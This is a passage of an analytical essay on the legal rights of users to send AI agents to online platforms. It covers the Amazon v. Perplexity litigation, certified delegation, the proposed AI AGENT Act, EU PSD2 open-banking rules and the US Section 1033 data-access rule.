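The appeals court turned Amazon down on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. If that evidence concerned how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the finding that the August ruling rests on.

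Amazon's block on Muse also relied on contract. The pop-up told shoppers that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and reminded them that they had agreed to those conditions, although Amazon's dispute was with Meta.

A contract between Amazon and its customers does not necessarily bind Perplexity. WSGR Data Advisor lists other claims that the ruling left open. Amazon might argue that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break their agreements (tortious interference) or violated the federal ban on circumventing technical locks that protect copyrighted works. It might also argue that Perplexity harmfully interfered with someone else's movable property (trespass to chattels), in this case Amazon's servers.

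Goldman gives an older example of a provider losing on such grounds. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats before the public could. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, while RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. If the user is always the one who acts, RMG perhaps should not have been held responsible. Goldman suggests that courts may reconcile the two results by examining how much a provider helps, but nobody yet knows how much help makes a provider responsible.

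### The case for a right to delegate

The law so far mostly protects a platform's choice of whether to admit users' agents. Pattison and colleagues argue that it should also protect a user's choice to send one. Their argument has four steps.

1. Alice is entitled to do certain things on the marketplace, such as reading listings and writing to sellers.
2. An agent that stays within her instructions is a means of doing those things, as a browser is.
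3. The marketplace therefore needs a reason to refuse the agent that it would not need if it had simply never dealt with her.
4. A good reason has to concern something the agent does or is likely to do, and the restriction has to be proportionate to it.

The right to send an agent comes with a duty of disclosure for both the agent and the platform. The agent should identify itself as an agent and, where an account is involved, say who authorised it. The platform should disclose its restrictions and the reasons for them, and should not secretly slow the agent or show it a false error. These duties depend on each other because providers won't label their agents if platforms then block them, and platforms have little reason to admit agents that hide what they are.

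Neither company in Amazon v. Perplexity met this standard. Perplexity would not announce its agent, and Amazon wanted the announcement so that it could refuse the agent regardless of what the agent did.

The second step is open to challenge, because a person entitled to do something isn't always entitled to send someone else to do it. A gym member can't send a friend to use the equipment, and a student can't send one to sit an exam, because it matters who turns up. It matters much less when someone buys a lens. The marketplace needs payment and an address, and it would not object if Alice's brother typed the order for her. It matters more in a support group, where members expect to be talking to other people. So the argument works best for transactions and reading, and less well for conversation.

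The first step also has a weakness, because Alice's entitlement comes largely from the marketplace's terms, which could grant access only to people who operate the site by hand. In that case, she was never entitled to do what the agent does. Pattison and colleagues need a source of entitlement outside the contract, such as a statute or the public's interest in how an important service treats its customers. Their case is therefore better understood as an argument for changing the law than as a description of current law.

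### Property, competition and money

A platform can reply that it owns its servers and may therefore choose whom to admit. Amazon's spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared Muse with delivery apps, which need the agreement of the restaurants they deliver for, and with online travel agencies that sell airline tickets.

The comparison fits some agents better than others. A delivery app is a business that presents a restaurant to the public, sets its own charges and may damage the restaurant's reputation. A friend who collects someone's meal does none of this, and the restaurant has no say in the arrangement. Muse has features of both. It acts for one customer at a time, but Meta designs and runs it and could one day favour shops that pay. The case for treating an agent like the friend is stronger if its provider takes no money from sellers and lets the user decide where to shop.

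American courts have also required more than ownership in cases about computers. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a federal court stopped an auction-search site's program from visiting eBay. The program visited about 100,000 times a day, which was at most about 1.5% of eBay's requests, but the judge reasoned that eBay's systems could suffer if others were free to do the same. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), California's Supreme Court refused to stop a former employee from sending critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. It found no trespass because the emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers.

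Under these decisions, Alice's five agents would be unlikely to amount to a trespass, but all of a provider's agents together might. The platform's property claim is therefore strongest when it is about the load that agents put on its systems. A rate limit or a fee can usually deal with load, so load is a poor reason for refusing every agent.

Competition law gives American users little help. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon had favoured its own customers over those of rivals that depended on its network. The Supreme Court found no breach of antitrust law, because even a monopolist may generally choose whom to deal with. The court thought forcing companies to share what they had built would weaken the incentive to build it, and judges were badly placed to set the terms of sharing. It recognised a narrow exception for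 some companies that abandon a profitable arrangement with a rival.

Perplexity would have difficulty getting around Trinko, because it never had an arrangement with Amazon that Amazon could abandon. But the decision only limits what courts can find in existing antitrust law, and Congress can still enact a duty to share. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed such a duty on Verizon's network, and regulators had enforced it. The warning in Trinko about incentives still matters to anyone drafting a right to delegate, because a marketplace that must admit every agent for free has less reason to spend money on the reviews and product data those agents will use.

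European law is somewhat more favourable to outsiders. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its car dashboard system. The court held that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform it developed for others to use, even if the outside app could succeed without it. The company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise, it may take a reasonable time to provide access and charge an appropriate fee. A shop's website is not obviously a platform of that kind, and the ruling doesn't cover companies that aren't dominant.

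Lost advertising revenue is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose a marketplace earns $2 from advertising on an average order, but an order placed by an agent earns it nothing and costs it 3 cents in computing and 20 cents in expected fraud. If the law limited the marketplace's fee to cost and risk, it could charge 23 cents and would still be $2 worse off. If agents placed a quarter of all orders, it would have to recover 50 cents on every order to make up the loss, perhaps through higher commissions. People who shop by hand would then see the advertisements and also pay part of the cost of serving people who use agents.

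A fee that also replaced lost advertising income would avoid this, but a platform could then price out any agent by claiming large losses. The fee would also protect income that may depend on steering shoppers towards products they would not otherwise choose. A reasonable compromise would let a platform charge agents for service at a published price that was the same for every provider, including the platform's own agent. The platform would then have to keep the price low enough for its own customers to accept.

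These objections justify conditions on a right to delegate, but they do not defeat it. The case for the right is stronger for some services and users than for others. If a shop refuses their agent, people can buy a lens from another shop, but they can't so easily move a bank account, a pension or years of contacts. A disabled person may have no practical way to use a service except through an agent. A law could reasonably begin with services that are hard to leave and with disabled users.

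### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu compare three ways to decide whether an agent may enter a platform. Under platform control, the platform decides. Under user control, the user's permission is enough. Under certified delegation, an agent must have the user's permission and also meet agreed conditions, and the platform may not refuse a qualifying agent merely because it prefers to.

Letting platforms decide which agents to allow protects their sites against unsafe agents but also lets them exclude rivals. If users decide instead, platforms lose that power, but a user can't judge how well an agent resists hijacking, and a bad choice may harm other people. Certification is meant to separate safety decisions from the platform's commercial interests, but it raises the new problem of who issues the certificates and what they cost.

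Zhang and Xu also simulate these arrangements, to illustrate how their model behaves under chosen assumptions and not to measure what would happen on a real platform. A simpler calculation with invented figures shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to use agents, each agent is worth $10 a month to its user, and each harmful agent costs other people $200 a month. Certification costs $1 per agent each month and keeps out 80% of harmful agents and 5% of harmless ones.

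| Arrangement | Net monthly benefit if 20 agents are harmful | Net monthly benefit if 5 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The platform refuses all agents | $0 | $0 |
| The user's permission is enough | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Certified delegation | $7,550 | about $8,260 |

Certification does better than the other arrangement when 2% of agents are harmful, worse when 0.5% are, and about equally well at 1%. That break-even rate would be higher if certification cost more or rejected more harmless agents. A legislature could therefore require certification only for payments and other actions that can do serious harm, and let people send uncertified agents to read listings.

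A certificate also describes the agent's design, not its user's intentions. Even if Provider A had a valid certificate, Alice could tell its agent to pester sellers. Certified delegation would protect her agents from an unjustified provider-level block, but the marketplace would still need a way to restrict Alice.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would create a form of this right in US law. A draft appeared in June 2026, and the bill was introduced in the Senate on 21 July. Its central provision would let a user designate an agent to act for them on a platform. The marketplace could then no longer refuse Alice's delivery tracker simply because it is an agent.

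In exchange, providers would have to keep the records and exercise the care described earlier, or they could be deregistered. The bill is therefore closer to certified delegation than to user control.

The bill would still let a platform revoke a designated agent's access, but only on grounds that the bill recognises. The platform would therefore have to justify excluding the agent, whereas Amazon's present terms bar a customer's agent unless Amazon agrees to admit it. Much would depend on how courts read those grounds. If a general reference to security were enough, platforms could continue most of the blocks of autumn 2026 by citing it.

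The bill also lets platforms set thresholds for agents' use and charge fees, if these are proportional to cost and risk. In the earlier example, the marketplace could charge 23 cents for an agent's order but could not add $2 for the missing advertisements. It could also set a lower threshold for payments than for reading, since a payment carries more risk. The wording fits load and fraud well but unwanted messages less well, because these messages cost the marketplace very little and mainly bother the sellers. A strict message limit would qualify only if "risk" included risks to other users.

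Before revoking access, a platform would have to give notice and allow the agent's side time to fix the problem. The proposed cure period is 14 days, but the figure is in square brackets, which drafters use for unsettled details. Two weeks is not much time for a provider that has to repair and test its software, but it would be far too long for the sellers if the agent could carry on in the meantime. At ten messages a minute, Alice's agent could send 201,600 messages in 14 days. A cure period only makes sense if the platform can impose a narrow hold at once and the 14 days delay only the complete loss of access.

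The last step is an appeal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. An outside appeal would help a provider that a large platform had shut out, because the platform would no longer have the final say in a dispute that affects its own commercial interests. It would do less for Alice, whose two-week message limit would probably end before the FTC decided. The agency would also have to decide how to handle thousands of small complaints about individual accounts.

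The bill's sanctions fall mainly on agents and their providers. It barely addresses users who give a well-made agent abusive instructions, limits that follow such users from one provider to another, or users whom a platform has punished by mistake. If the marketplace removed Provider A's agent, Alice could designate one from Provider B and start again. If it closed her account, her right to designate an agent might be worthless, since the agent would have no account to use. A revised bill could let platforms restrict a user's delegated access across all providers, and require the same notice and appeal for that user as for a provider.

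The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A senator could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would receive a new number and have to start again in committee.

### What open banking has already tried

Banks in the European Union have for years had to give access to outside companies that their customers choose. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a customer can authorise a company to read a payment account or start a payment from it, and the bank can't require a contract with that company first. This is the nearest thing to a tested right to delegate, although the directive was written with budgeting apps in mind, not AI agents.

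The system works much like certified delegation. The outside company needs a licence or registration from a financial regulator, carries insurance or a similar guarantee, and identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate. The customer must prove their identity to the bank when granting access and again at intervals, and also approves most payments individually.

The EU's technical rules let the company fetch a customer's information each time the customer actively asks for it. Otherwise, the company may connect no more than four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the customer agree to more. If Alice asked her agent 50 questions about her account in an afternoon, it could look up the answer to each. But if it checked her balance every ten minutes, all day and night, without being asked, it would make 144 connections, 140 over the default limit.

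This is a sensible way to limit background checks without making an agent useless when its owner needs it. But it depends on knowing whether the customer is present, and the bank largely has to rely on what the intermediary reports. Presence was easier to determine when it meant that someone had opened an app. If Alice tells an agent on Monday to move money whenever her balance falls below $500, it is unclear whether she is actively requesting the balance check the agent makes on Thursday. A rule for agents would have to settle this, and the cautious choice is to count a standing instruction as background use.

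PSD2 allows a bank to refuse an intermediary only for objective reasons, supported by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that intermediary. Disliking the intermediary's business model is not enough.

1. The bank tells the customer that it is refusing access and why, if possible beforehand and otherwise immediately afterwards. It may stay silent if an explanation would endanger security or break the law.
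2. It reports the incident to the financial regulator at once.
3. The regulator assesses the case and takes action if necessary.
4. The bank restores access when the reasons for the refusal no longer exist.

Unlike the AI AGENT Act's cure period, this lets the bank act before the other side has time to respond, and the regulator reviews the decision afterwards. That order suits agents better, since they can do harm in minutes. The automatic report also discourages weak excuses, because the bank has to defend each refusal to an authority that can compare it with other refusals.

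Banks and newcomers remained in conflict after the directive. In 2020, the European Banking Authority published an opinion on obstacles that banks had put in the way, such as making customers prove their identity more often than necessary or confirm a consent they had already given. Each extra step could look like a security measure, but together they could make customers give up. A right to send an agent could fail in the same way if platforms admitted agents but required repeated confirmations for every task. Regulators would have to measure how often delegated tasks succeed, as well as how often platforms refuse them.

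PSD2 deals mostly with misconduct by the intermediary. If the customer commits fraud, the bank uses its ordinary powers over the account. The European rules therefore offer a good model for refusing a provider, but none for limiting a single customer across several agents.

The United States has tried to establish a similar right with less success. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to give consumers their account data on request. The Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual." In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement the section. Banks would have had to share data free of charge with companies their customers authorised. They could have refused a company over a specific risk, such as poor security, and limited how often it connected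 if the limits were reasonable and didn't discriminate. An authorisation would have expired after a year unless the customer renewed it.

The rule covered data and did not oblige banks to let an outside agent operate an account. Even so, banks challenged it in court on the day it came out. After a change of government, the Bureau argued in May 2025 that the rule was unlawful, then announced that it would rewrite the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule during the rewrite. JPMorgan Chase signed its contracts to charge data aggregators during that period, when the ban on fees was not in force.

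In its call for comments on a new version, the Bureau asked whether banks should be able to charge fees to recover their costs, and who counts as a "representative" of the consumer. The banks that challenged the rule had argued that a representative must have a duty to act in the customer's interest, as a trustee does, and that a customer's click to approve a company was not enough. On that reading, a provider might have to accept such a duty to its users before its agents could claim access under the statute.
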